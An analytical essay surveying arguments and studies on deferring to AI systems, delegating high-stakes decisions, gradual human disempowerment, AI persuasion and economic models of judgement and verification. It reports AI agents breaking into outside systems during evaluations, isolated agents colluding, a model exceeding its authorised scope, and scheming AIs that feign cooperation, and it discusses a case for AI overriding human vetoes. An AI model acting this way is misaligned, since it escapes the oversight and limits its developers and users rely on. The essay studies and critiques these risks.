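Lange thinks that AI strengthens three standard objections to preemption. One is that even the best authority can overlook something a layperson knows. For example, an AI advising a doctor may not have been told that the patient spent yesterday moving a piano. Because the AI is usually right and its workings are hidden, the doctor may assume that it has already considered this, whereas she would probably ask a human colleague.

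Authority can also reinforce itself. Members of a closed sect can't easily find out that their leaders are wrong, because they have learned to trust nobody else. An AI that selects what its users read could have the same effect without their noticing. Lange adds that AI systems lack the hesitation and visible slips that reveal a bad expert. This is less true of today's chatbots, which express doubts and give reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

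The remaining objection is that preemption takes away the grounds for people's beliefs. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained label doesn't understand the diagnosis, so she can't tell when to revise it.

Lange proposes a "total evidence" view instead, on which the AI's verdict is a weighty reason that people add to their own. Users should withhold or reconsider their deference if:

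- the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it;
- they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise they should defer. This view is closer to preemption than it first appears. Somebody who favours preemption can accept the first two exceptions, because a system is no authority when it is outside its field or often wrong. The disagreement is about the last exception, and Lange seems right about it. The doctor who knows about the piano should use that knowledge, even if she only tells the system and asks again.

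Lange also hopes that his view will keep experts' skills alive, because they must stay alert for exceptions. But experts can still lose those skills through lack of practice. If an exception comes up in one case out of five hundred, the doctor defers in the other 499. Lange thinks few current systems deserve this kind of deference. He thinks narrow medical-imaging tools come closest, provided they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and let doctors question odd results.

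### How much alignment delegation needs

So far the AI has only supplied beliefs. Once it also makes choices, its goals matter, because it can judge the facts very well and still choose badly for you. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at Anthropic, work out how close its goals have to be to yours. They start from the fact that people already delegate to agents with different aims, such as financial advisers who charge fees their clients would rather not pay.

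Suppose first that you and the AI have the same goals and differ only in your beliefs. Then you should be willing to let it make any decision whatever only if you *totally trust* it, which means that

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. Here E_π is your expectation and E is the AI's. If you learn that the AI expects a treatment to add at least three years to a patient's life, you must then expect at least three years yourself, and the same goes for every other quantity that could bear on a decision.

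The condition for delegating every decision to an AI is stricter if its goals may differ from yours. Whenever you would prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants, the AI must prefer it too. Otherwise there could be a choice between two acts on which you would want to overrule the AI, so you would not be willing to delegate everything. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment.

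Delegating one kind of decision requires much less, as they show with a bet on the weather. Suppose you think rain is as likely as not, and someone will offer you a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price you don't yet know. An AI forecasts a 60% chance of rain on days when it does rain and 40% on days when it doesn't, so its forecasts always lean the right way but are much too close to 50%. If the ticket costs 50 cents, buying it yourself gains you nothing on average, while the AI would buy it only on rainy days, for an average gain of 25 cents. Whatever the price, delegating does at least as well on average as deciding without the forecast. Yet if the ticket costs 90 cents and you learn that the AI's forecast is 60%, you will want to buy and the AI won't. You can therefore gain by delegating to an AI even if you would sometimes reverse its choices.

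An AI may also face different decisions than you would. A system that negotiates thousands of contracts an hour has options that no person has, including sophisticated manipulation, and can get into situations that no person would. The choice to delegate then depends on how well you would handle your decisions compared with how well the AI would handle the different ones it faces. A capable but somewhat misaligned AI may do better than you, or it may do far more damage than you could.

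The model describes agents with consistent goals, which current AI systems often lack. It also assumes that people can assign sensible probabilities to the AI's possible goals. That would be very hard if the AI behaved well until it had an important decision to make and only then pursued its own goals.

### Trust handoff and decision handoff

Being able to trust an AI system is different from wanting it to decide. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecasting scenario, named the two in March 2026. A *trust handoff* gives AI systems the power to harm us, and a *decision handoff* lets them make the choices. Kokotajlo illustrated the distinction with small examples from his own programming and large ones from the scenario.

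| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Trust handoff | A programmer uses code in which the AI could have hidden security flaws that he would not notice | A company lets thousands of copies of a superhuman system help run its network security and design the next system |
| Decision handoff | A programmer states a goal and accepts whatever the AI suggests, unless it is obviously absurd | A committee approves a treaty that AI systems negotiated, because the AI has talked it out of every earlier objection |

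An AI could be safe to have around and still be the wrong one to put in charge. A charity's board faces the same two worries when it hires a director. A candidate might lie to the board and refuse to leave when dismissed, or might be perfectly honest and obedient but have a different attitude to risk, and so take the charity in a direction the board didn't want.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues think that handing over to AI is sometimes the better choice. A government in an arms race on the brink of war might do better to let AI systems run its diplomacy, and two countries that doubt each other's word might both trust AI systems to enforce a treaty. But they expect most of the people who run powerful AI programmes to hand over trust too early, while the risk is still high, and decisions too late, when the human in the loop mostly slows things down. For a time, AI systems might then be able to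 take over if they tried, yet lack the authority to solve many problems that they could solve. The group says it isn't confident about this. The delay in handing over decisions could also be sensible, for the reason the charity's board would give.

One commenter, Onni, finds both terms imprecise. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and its shareholders spend little time watching them. Yet it seems odd to say that the shareholders have handed over trust, because so many incentives keep the employees in line. If the terms have no clear boundary, people may also argue about whether a handoff is inevitable without noticing that they mean different things. Onni would prefer to discuss how much oversight people keep, how well they have designed the checks, and whether one AI holds the power or several competing ones do.

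Those are better things to measure, and they change gradually. The distinction still helps, because a company could add excellent checks against sabotage while its managers still approve every plan without reading it. Another commenter pointed to a case that fits neither term neatly. A president who makes every decision himself, but bases them on briefings written by an AI, has still handed over a good deal.

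### Handing over most high-stakes decisions

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the most ambitious case for delegation in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. The post argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and should revise their values in response to good moral arguments instead of preserving ours. Its three main reasons for delegating are virtue, competence and speed.

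The argument from virtue is that evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, whereas developers can aim directly at honesty or compassion, so there is no obvious limit to how good an AI could be. Bentham's Bulldog believes present models are already nicer and more reflective than people, mainly because they answer high-stakes questions more reasonably than most people would. But developers train models to give answers that people approve of, so we should expect good answers whether or not the models would use real power well.

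Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over superintelligent AI to letting a rank amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would certainly make Carlsen play worse. But nobody doubts that Carlsen is trying to win, and the most he can lose is a game. A veto over AI is more like insurance against disaster. Suppose that one proposal in a thousand is disastrous, and that human reviewers catch 30% of the disasters but wrongly block 10% of the good proposals. If each wrongly blocked proposal loses 1 unit of value, the veto is worth having as long as a disaster loses more than about 333 units. Even poor judges can therefore be worth keeping, although judges who never catch a disaster only do harm. Removing the veto makes sense only when people have good grounds, beyond the AI's superior intelligence, for thinking that disastrous proposals are extremely rare.

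Speed is a good reason to delegate some decisions, such as how to respond to a fast cyberattack, because people would take too long to make them. It is a weaker reason to delegate the decisions that Bentham's Bulldog cares about most, which concern how to use the resources of distant space, since the blogger says those would take a very long time to reach. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* also raises the possibility that AI systems in charge would slow progress down, because they too would fear its pace and might be better at negotiating a slowdown. If so, much of the hurry comes from people's failure to coordinate, which they could in principle fix without handing over everything else.

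These arguments rest on a view about how much is at stake. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world following a fair compromise among reasonable values would be worth less than a tenth of one following the correct values, and that a world nobody guides by any particular values would be worth less than a tenth of that. On this view, human control would probably produce the unguided world, which has less than 1% of the value of the best one.

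A disagreement in population ethics shows how the gap could be so wide. Some philosophers think the best world is the one with the most total happiness, even if it consists of vast numbers of lives barely worth living. Others think adding a life improves the world only if that life's happiness exceeds some threshold, and they might consider the same world worse than an empty one. Choosing the wrong theory could lose nearly all the value a world could have. Someone who mainly wants people on Earth to live good lives would see much less difference between the worlds, and so would have less reason to gamble.

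Bentham's Bulldog objects to keeping humans in charge with AI as their adviser, because people would ignore the most important advice. For example, wild animals may suffer on an enormous scale, and most people would not care much if a superintelligent AI told them so. This may well be true, but it means that delegation beats advice mainly when the AI does something people reject even after hearing the reasons. The problem is that people could not tell from the outside whether the AI was overriding them because it had found a strange moral truth or because it was misaligned.

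### Whether humans may lose their say

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that handing decisions to AI would leave humans with little political power but argues that the benefits outweigh this. Democracy may be valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions, and few people object that children can't vote. Humans could also keep the solar system and leave distant space to AI. Above all, nearly all future minds may be digital, and humans might treat them terribly. Giving them political rights would transfer most decisions to AI because there would be so many of them.

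The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans. On that figure, even a one-in-a-million chance that AI rule helps them amounts to an expected billion beneficiaries for each human who loses a say. But an equal chance that AI rule harms them would count just as much against it, so the number of digital minds can't settle whether to hand over decisions. That depends on whether AI rulers would be more likely than humans to treat digital minds well, which again depends on the AI systems' goals. Protecting digital minds also doesn't require handing them the decisions, just as the law protects children without letting them vote.

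One reader, commenting on the website of Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, worries about who would control AI voters, since companies and states can rewrite an AI's mind in a way they can't rewrite a person's. If digital minds could vote, the powerful could create huge numbers of them to vote in their creators' interests. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AI systems controlled this way would not be virtuous, and that the proposal covers only virtuous ones. The reader makes the good point that a company could build virtuous systems, wait until they held power, and then change them.

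The essay suggests that, as a safeguard, governments could hand over a decision only if AI systems from several rival companies agreed on the plan and outside investigators checked for collusion. This would make it harder for a single company to take control, but it would help less against errors that the systems share because their developers trained them on similar material.

### Whether people could check the conditions

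Bentham's Bulldog would not hand power to today's AI systems, and sets six conditions for any handover. People should have strong evidence that the systems are aligned. The systems should be good at philosophy and interested in finding moral truths. They should be willing to change their values rather than lock in the ones they start with. Their preferences should still be coherent and change only for good reasons. They should be intelligent enough for the decisions they are given, which for most decisions means far more intelligent than people. And they should first have proved themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

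A company's results and many kinds of intelligence are fairly easy to judge, but philosophical ability is harder because nobody knows the right answers. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates but below doctoral students, and estimates a chance of about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even that estimate leaves about a 40% chance that the best of the three worlds is out of reach.

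In one suggested test, human philosophers grade the first AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the best of those grade the next generation, and so on. The test relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. However, small errors could accumulate. If each round had a 95% chance of picking systems that really were better, the chance that ten rounds in a row would succeed is only about 60%.

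Another test, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, would give several superintelligent systems different methods of reasoning. People would see which systems did best in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and trust those systems on ethics. But the blogger concedes that good reasoning about checkable matters may differ from good reasoning about ethics. A reader at Forethought adds that if the fields differ, people should try to adjust for the differences instead of just trusting the best performers.

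The *AI Philosophy Competition*, under way in 2026, was a more modest test. It invited essays written mainly by AI, with a deadline of 31 October and results due at the end of January. The judges, who include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, can assess whether an essay is good philosophy, but a good essay may still reach the wrong conclusion.

The conditions on alignment and open-mindedness may also conflict. Another of Forethought's readers asks why an AI aligned with human values would adopt a morality that contradicts them. It could if its principals had told it to do whatever is right. But then they couldn't tell whether it was obeying them, since any surprising act might be what they had asked for.

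Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry that a handover would be permanent by pointing out that human rule can also lock in bad institutions. But people who keep power can hand it over later, whereas people who have given it up can get it back only if the AI systems agree or have left them some means of compelling its return. The blogger does recommend a legal process for taking power back if the handover comes early.

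### Deferring only as far as necessary

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) makes a much narrower proposal. Its lead author, Ryan Greenblatt, is mainly concerned with an AI company that has little time and dangerous rivals. As the company's AI systems become more capable, checking everything they do becomes too slow, and eventually people could no longer contain a system that turned against them. The company might then let its AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside dangers and choosing a strategy.

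Greenblatt would defer to systems only slightly more capable than this work requires, and he puts the required level at about that of top human experts. More capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to be *schemers*, which pretend to cooperate while pursuing their own aims. They would also add little speed, because expert-level systems might already work more than 30 times faster than people, and most of the delay would come from the months that humans need to prepare.

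Greenblatt also wants humans to keep the long-run choices about values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space. Bentham's Bulldog would give these same choices to AI. Greenblatt wants AI systems to stay *corrigible* to some group of people, meaning that they follow the group's orders, are honest with it, let it change their instructions, and don't manipulate it. He thinks that building an AI to pursue the good directly adds further risks and is substantially worse. He has the better case, because people who have kept control can still correct a mistake about values, although a corrigible AI is only as good as the people it obeys.

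Greenblatt doesn't think the first systems need to be perfect, because he expects them to work on making their successors more trustworthy. He calls the range of good enough starting points a "Basin of Good Deference". If the first systems fall 10% short of full trustworthiness and each generation halves the shortfall, it is about 0.3% after five generations. If each generation instead increases the shortfall by half, it is about 76%. Trustworthiness is not a single number, but the same small flaw could shrink or grow depending on how well the systems do this work, which people would find very hard to check. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but doesn't know how easy it would be to get into.

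Given a good start, he tentatively puts the chance that the systems would manage the risks at over 90%, even if they had only about a month's lead over those risks. That estimate covers only the case of a good start. If the chance of a good start were 50%, and a bad start always ended badly, the overall chance that deference would go well would be about 45%. Most of his discussion also assumes that the company has dealt with scheming and other problems that would make its tests misleading. For a careful company with months to spare, he thinks scheming would probably account for most of the remaining risk.

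He says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. But if time ran out, he thinks it could make sense to defer even to systems that were probably scheming, because the alternatives might be worse. A company that accepted this reasoning would have a strong incentive to decide that time had run out.

Commercial pressure won't necessarily fix these problems. A scheming AI looks as good to customers as an honest one, and perhaps better, since it is trying to impress them. Companies may also dislike some of the qualities that make deference safer. A system with sound judgement might tell its developer that the company is being reckless, and the company could then train it not to. The company could also ask the system for safety advice and ignore any advice to slow down.

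### Whether present systems qualify

Present systems don't meet the conditions that advocates of large-scale delegation set. Bentham's Bulldog says that current models lack stable preferences over time, and few of them would count as authorities under Lange's account. Reports from 2026 give a more direct reason for caution. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during security evaluations. In August, OpenAI reported a similar attack by its own agents. METR investigated the OpenAI case and found that agents meant to be isolated had communicated and worked together. In September, news reports said that OpenAI had shelved a planned release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

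These incidents do not show that the systems were scheming, since an agent can exceed its authority simply by pursuing its task too hard. Anthropic's cases happened in misconfigured evaluations, so the people who set them up were partly at fault, and METR concluded that the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. But Bentham's Bulldog asks for consistently good behaviour in important situations where a system could misbehave, and Greenblatt asks for systems that accept human limits. The incidents are evidence against both conditions being met. The cooperation among agents also weakens the hope that several AI systems could safely monitor one another.

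Narrower delegation can still be justified. A hospital can reasonably rely on a well-tested system to read scans, since it can check the readings against what later happens to patients and switch the system off if they prove unreliable. It would be much harder to justify letting the same kind of system control the hospital's network and budget and choose its own replacement.

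## The case that reliance costs humans control

A single hospital that lets AI read its scans gives up very little control. But if every hospital, bank, newspaper and ministry makes a similar choice, each for good reasons, people as a whole could lose far more control than any of them meant to give up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, the conference version of their paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, that this could happen without any AI system seizing power or a sudden jump in what AI can do.

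### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work and consent. A company that mistreats its staff loses them, and a government whose citizens are sick and illiterate collects little tax. This dependence protects people, although nobody set it up for that purpose.

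AI could end the dependence of the economy, culture and the state on people. Companies would replace workers, and later the managers who decide what to make. Few companies could avoid this, because one that kept people in charge would pay more and move more slowly than its rivals. AI systems would also produce more of the news, stories and companionship that shape people's opinions, and do more of the state's administration and policing.

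The cultural part of the argument is the least obvious. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though mostly critical of the argument, grants that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A society that persuaded everyone to stop farming would starve, and the idea would die with it. Once machines do the farming, such an idea can spread even if it harms the people who hold it.

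Losses in one area then make the others harder to defend. People who earn less can pay for fewer campaigns and newspapers. A government that depends on AI companies for revenue has a reason to go easy on them, and voters who have heard for years that machines decide better may ask it to hand over more. The same links could also help people, since voters might tax AI companies to fund independent newspapers. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario includes only the feedback that makes matters worse.

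*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises Bales's distinction between domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, and disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. Gradual disempowerment could consist entirely of disenfranchisement.

### A state that no longer needs taxed work

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on people's work. If half the workforce went on strike indefinitely, the government would lose 30% of its revenue, so it has to negotiate. Now suppose AI does nearly all the work and the economy triples. The government collects $300 billion, almost all of it from companies that run AI systems and only $6 billion from human work, so the same strike would cost it 1% of its revenue.

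Reliance on AI also changes a ruler's reasons to spend on citizens. If each dollar spent on schools brings in $1.50 of later tax, even a selfish ruler will pay for schools. If it brings in five cents, school funding depends on the ruler's goodwill or on voters. Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because special forces refused to storm the parliament building, but automated forces would refuse such an order only if someone had trained them to.

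The citizens in this example can still vote, and they may well be richer than before, but the vote may not be enough to keep their government responsive to them. Governments court pensioners, who do little paid work, but pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Oil states are a closer comparison. Many governments that live on oil money give their citizens little say, whereas Norway, a settled democracy before it found oil in 1969, has spent much of the money on its people. A country's institutions at the time the money arrives seem to matter a great deal, so citizens don't necessarily lose their say when the government stops relying on their taxes.

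Formal authority may also mean very little. Britain's tax office collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't set the rates. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people likewise keep formal authority but lose real influence. It calls the loss permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain that influence, and it adds that dependence on AI need not lead to that outcome.

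### Losing power and losing skill

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that delegation makes human abilities waste away, that people without those abilities cannot contest decisions, and that the loss becomes irreversible. This suggests that power comes from skill, which is only partly true. People can lose their bargaining power, their ability to understand and object, or their habit of deciding, and keeping up their skills would help much more with some of these losses than with others.

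People lose bargaining power when nobody needs what they can offer or withhold. The English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 could weave as well as ever, but factory owners could get cloth without them. Keeping their skills will likewise do little to help workers negotiate wages if AI does the same work for less. But a threat to switch an AI system off is believable only if people can manage without it, so a hospital whose doctors can still read scans is in a better position to reject a supplier's new terms.

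The ability to understand and object depends much more directly on skill. City engineers who have forgotten how to calculate loads can't see that an AI's plan for a bridge is unsafe. Engineers who stay in practice might also miss the danger, because the plan may be too complicated even for an engineer at peak skill.

People can lose the habit of making decisions while they still have the skill. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system which only gives advice gains influence at the rate its user stops second-guessing it. Suppose one recommendation in a hundred is harmful, and a manager spots it whenever she checks. If she checks nine recommendations in ten, one in a thousand does harm. If after a year of good advice she checks only one in ten, nine in a thousand do harm. The system hasn't changed, so a safety test before release would have missed the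 increase. Her skill may also fade later for lack of practice.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that humanity as a whole could lose its abilities, which he calls enfeeblement. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he observes that civilisation survives because each generation teaches the next, and estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on this. If machines can both store and apply the knowledge, people no longer have a practical reason to learn it. Russell cites E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live underground and depend on a machine for everything they need, until it breaks down and nobody knows how to repair it. He doubts there is a technical remedy, and thinks people would have to come to value ability and independence for their own sake.

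Enfeeblement is never-skilling that continues over generations, and it mainly affects whether people could reverse a loss of influence. They might regain their influence if they still knew how to do things like run a power grid, but without such skills they would have no means of doing so.

### Steering what people believe

When a state no longer needs to tax people's work, its citizens depend heavily on their votes for protection. Voting protects them only if they can judge for themselves what the government is doing, and people who get their beliefs from AI can be steered by the AI or by whoever controls it.

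The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, most of whom work at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

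| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best of 1,154 laypeople | Three hours of practice in a tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
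| AI | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual human persuader was reliably better than the AI.

The AI seems to have won because it wrote so much more. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted the size of the shift, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims barely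 correlated with their sense that their partner had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A single conversation therefore looks much less alarming, but someone who asks an assistant about the news every day may keep renewing the effect, and the experiments did not test repeated conversations. They also used paid volunteers talking to strangers, and few voters will read an AI's arguments for 14 minutes without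 being paid.

Knowing more about an issue seems to help people resist AI persuasion only slightly. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Warning people may help more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect, whereas earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not.

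In the study of warnings, the chatbot persuaded people, and about 96% of its claims passed an accuracy check. Persuasion of this kind may be good, since people ought to change their minds when they learn relevant facts. But an assistant can also steer you without lying, for example by giving you twenty true reasons for closing a hospital and none for keeping it open. It may not need to know much about you to do this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting findings on tailored messages. One experiment found them significantly more persuasive, while a later one found only a small gain.

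If both sides in an election use equally persuasive AI systems, the effects may largely cancel out. The companies that build these systems would still decide which positions the systems can be used to argue for, and people who had kept up their own debating skills would have no say in that.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička finds it implausible that people would mostly let all this happen, as they do in the gradual scenario. Workers such as weavers have rioted over new machines before, and unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike for rules on AI. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, facing a resistance movement of people who have lost their jobs or autonomy to it. He also expects countries to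 diverge, since the European Union's stronger protection of workers may help it absorb the shock better than the United States.

The British monarchy, often cited as an institution that gradually lost its power but kept its title, gives a similar reason to doubt the scenario. During that decline, Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him. If human influence declined like that, people would certainly notice.

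Noticing may not be enough, however. The machine-breakers of 1811 noticed, but soldiers put them down. Film and television writers won limits on AI in 2023 because the studios still needed their scripts. Resistance therefore has the best chance while people can still withhold something others need. Jedlička thinks the *expectation* of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives. People might then act early enough for a strike to matter, but they might also act on a mistaken view of what was coming, or fight one another.

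### Whether dependence is bad if the AI is good

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects to the assumption that losing decisions to AI is bad. Davidson suggests that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Aligned AI might even increase people's effective control by carrying out what they want more competently than officials do now. Davidson also asks whether people could deal with these problems as they emerge, since a gradual process gives more warning than a coup.

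This reply holds only if the AI is aligned with the right people. A system perfectly aligned with a company will help it lobby against its workers, and one perfectly aligned with a ministry may help it avoid awkward questions from voters. Waiting for problems to emerge also works only if people still have the power to fix them.

Another reply is that people already depend on specialists they can't check, as when they board an aeroplane without inspecting the engine. That is reasonable, but passengers rely on more than the pilot's skill. The pilot would die in the same crash, other pilots can investigate it, and the airline needs customers. Depending on AI could be as safe as flying, but only if something replaces these protections, such as independent systems that check each other and companies that pay for the damage.

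Bentham's Bulldog, who would hand most high-stakes decisions to morally reflective AI, replies that human rule has its own grave moral failures, so humans losing control doesn't by itself show that the world gets worse. Voters already hand power to representatives, and every generation eventually hands it to the next. But voters can dismiss their representatives, which weakens the first comparison. The comparison with generations is better, although people have much more experience raising children than training AI.

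This reply works only if the AI systems that end up in charge are virtuous, and a gradual process would tend to favour whichever systems make money. Bentham's Bulldog shares the worry about amoral profit-maximisers but expects even a slow handover to include distinct decisions, such as giving AI control of the legal system, when people could insist that the AI have good character. By then, though, people may have little bargaining power left. The failures of human rule are a reason to want better rulers, but they don't make competition more likely to produce them.

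### Whether abler humans could stop it

Training or human enhancement would help people follow what AI systems do, and would be the natural remedy if the main problem were lost skill. But they would do little for people's bargaining power unless enhanced people could work more cheaply than AI, which is unlikely given the evidence on implants, drugs and embryos.

Giving everybody a loyal AI assistant would be a quicker way of making people abler. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a post by Kulveit, accepts that this would help a little but points out that companies and states would get assistants too, and could afford better ones. Today, someone who sues a large company may still outwit it, because both sides think with human brains. Tomorrow her cheap model would face the company's most expensive one. The company's systems could also share information and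 work towards one goal, while millions of personal assistants served people who want different things. (The advantage is not all on one side, since assistants might also negotiate with each other far better than their owners can.)

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If the winning teams are those whose human members let the AI's values override their own, work will drift away from what people want even though a person is involved in all of it.

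A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, commenting on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, thinks much depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. The co-author imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first, while the less sophisticated ones refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trick.

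Intelligence alone may not be enough. Suppose each of a hundred companies can save $5 million a year by handing its staff's decisions to AI, and each handover costs every company $100,000 in sales because former staff have less to spend. Any one company gains $4.9 million by going ahead, but if all of them do it, each saves $5 million and loses $10 million in sales. More intelligent managers would see the problem sooner, but each company would still earn more by handing decisions over, whatever the others did. The companies need an enforceable agreement. Greater intelligence helps if it makes such agreements easier to design and enforce, but nobody yet knows whether it would.

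Kulveit's best guess is that people need something like a state committed to increasing its citizens' power. A reader of the post suggests one version, in which the government gives every citizen an equally powerful AI representative and the representatives debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. The reader adds that the government would have to ban unregulated competition outside this system, where richer and more reckless people could use stronger AI. Citizens would be more likely to get such a law from a government that still needed their work.

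## Economic and mathematical models of human judgement

Whether employers and governments keep needing people depends on which parts of thinking stay scarce once machines do most of it. Economists have tried to work this out with models. Each model shows what one must assume to conclude that people will still be needed. Researchers can test some of these assumptions, but no model can show that the conclusion is true.

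### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction is estimating what will happen, and judgement is working out how much each outcome matters and so what to do. AI makes prediction cheaper, which they think can make judgement more valuable.

Suppose an AI system estimates a 10% chance that a factory machine has a fault, and stopping the machine to check costs $50. If a missed fault costs $1,000, carrying on loses $100 on average, so the manager should stop the machine. If a missed fault costs $300, carrying on loses only $30 on average, so she should keep it running. The forecast is the same in both cases, and her decision depends on whether she puts the cost of a missed fault above or below $500. An accountant might be able to estimate that cost, but if the fault could injure someone, the manager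 can't determine how much weight an injury deserves by collecting more data about the machine.

Better prediction can make her valuation matter more or less. If she knows only that the machine has a fault on 2% of days, carrying on loses $6 or $20 on average. Both are less than the $50 that stopping costs, so she carries on whichever valuation is right. If an AI system picks out the one day in five when the risk is 10%, carrying on loses $30 or $100 on average on those days, so the better choice depends on her valuation. If a system detects every fault with certainty, she stops whenever it reports one, because $50 is less than either $300 or $1,000, and her valuation no longer matters. Other decisions depend on values however good the forecast is. A patient who knows for certain that a drug will give her three more months, and make her sick for two of them, still has to decide whether to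 take it.

An AI system can learn a person's judgement if she makes the same kind of choice repeatedly. Suppose it costs a factory manager $50 to stop a machine and prevent a possible fault. If she stops it when the risk of a fault is 10%, she must value a missed fault at more than $500, and if she keeps it running at 8%, at less than $625. After these two choices, the system can make most of her later ones. But it has only learned what a fault costs on an ordinary day, so its estimate may be too low when the factory is making hospital ventilators.

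Economists disagree about how long people will keep this advantage. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) write in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that Agrawal and his colleagues assume a lasting "flexibility gap", because machines rely on valuations people specified in advance, while people can adapt on the spot. Catalini and colleagues think the gap will shrink as AI systems that keep learning and can simulate the results of their actions increasingly work out the best action for themselves. They are probably right that such a system would read the order book and notice the ventilators, but knowing that the customer is a hospital doesn't determine how much weight its patients should get against the factory's profits.

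### Checking as the scarce resource

Catalini and colleagues think the lasting limit is verification, meaning people's capacity to check what machines have done and take responsibility for it. People's time limits this capacity, even if they can recognise good work.

In their model every task has a cost of automating it, which falls as computing power and data grow, and a cost of verifying the result:

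cost of verifying = *w* × *t* / *S*.

*w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time it takes to discover a mistake, and *S* is the expert's stock of experience. A programmer sees at once that her code won't run, but an investor may wait ten years to learn that a company was a bad investment. Firms use AI for a task when it is cheaper than a person, and they verify the result only if that costs less than they are willing to spend on safety. These two conditions divide work into four kinds.

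| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does it cheaply** | A short piece of code | A huge program that passes its tests but hides a security flaw |
| **AI doesn't do it cheaply** | Fitting a kitchen | Choosing which untried inventor to back |

As computing gets cheaper, more tasks move into the top row, but nothing moves them into the left-hand column. Firms will often use AI for the unchecked tasks anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues give the amount of harmful output, which looks like good work until the mistake comes to light, as

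(1 − alignment) × (1 − share verified) × amount of machine work.

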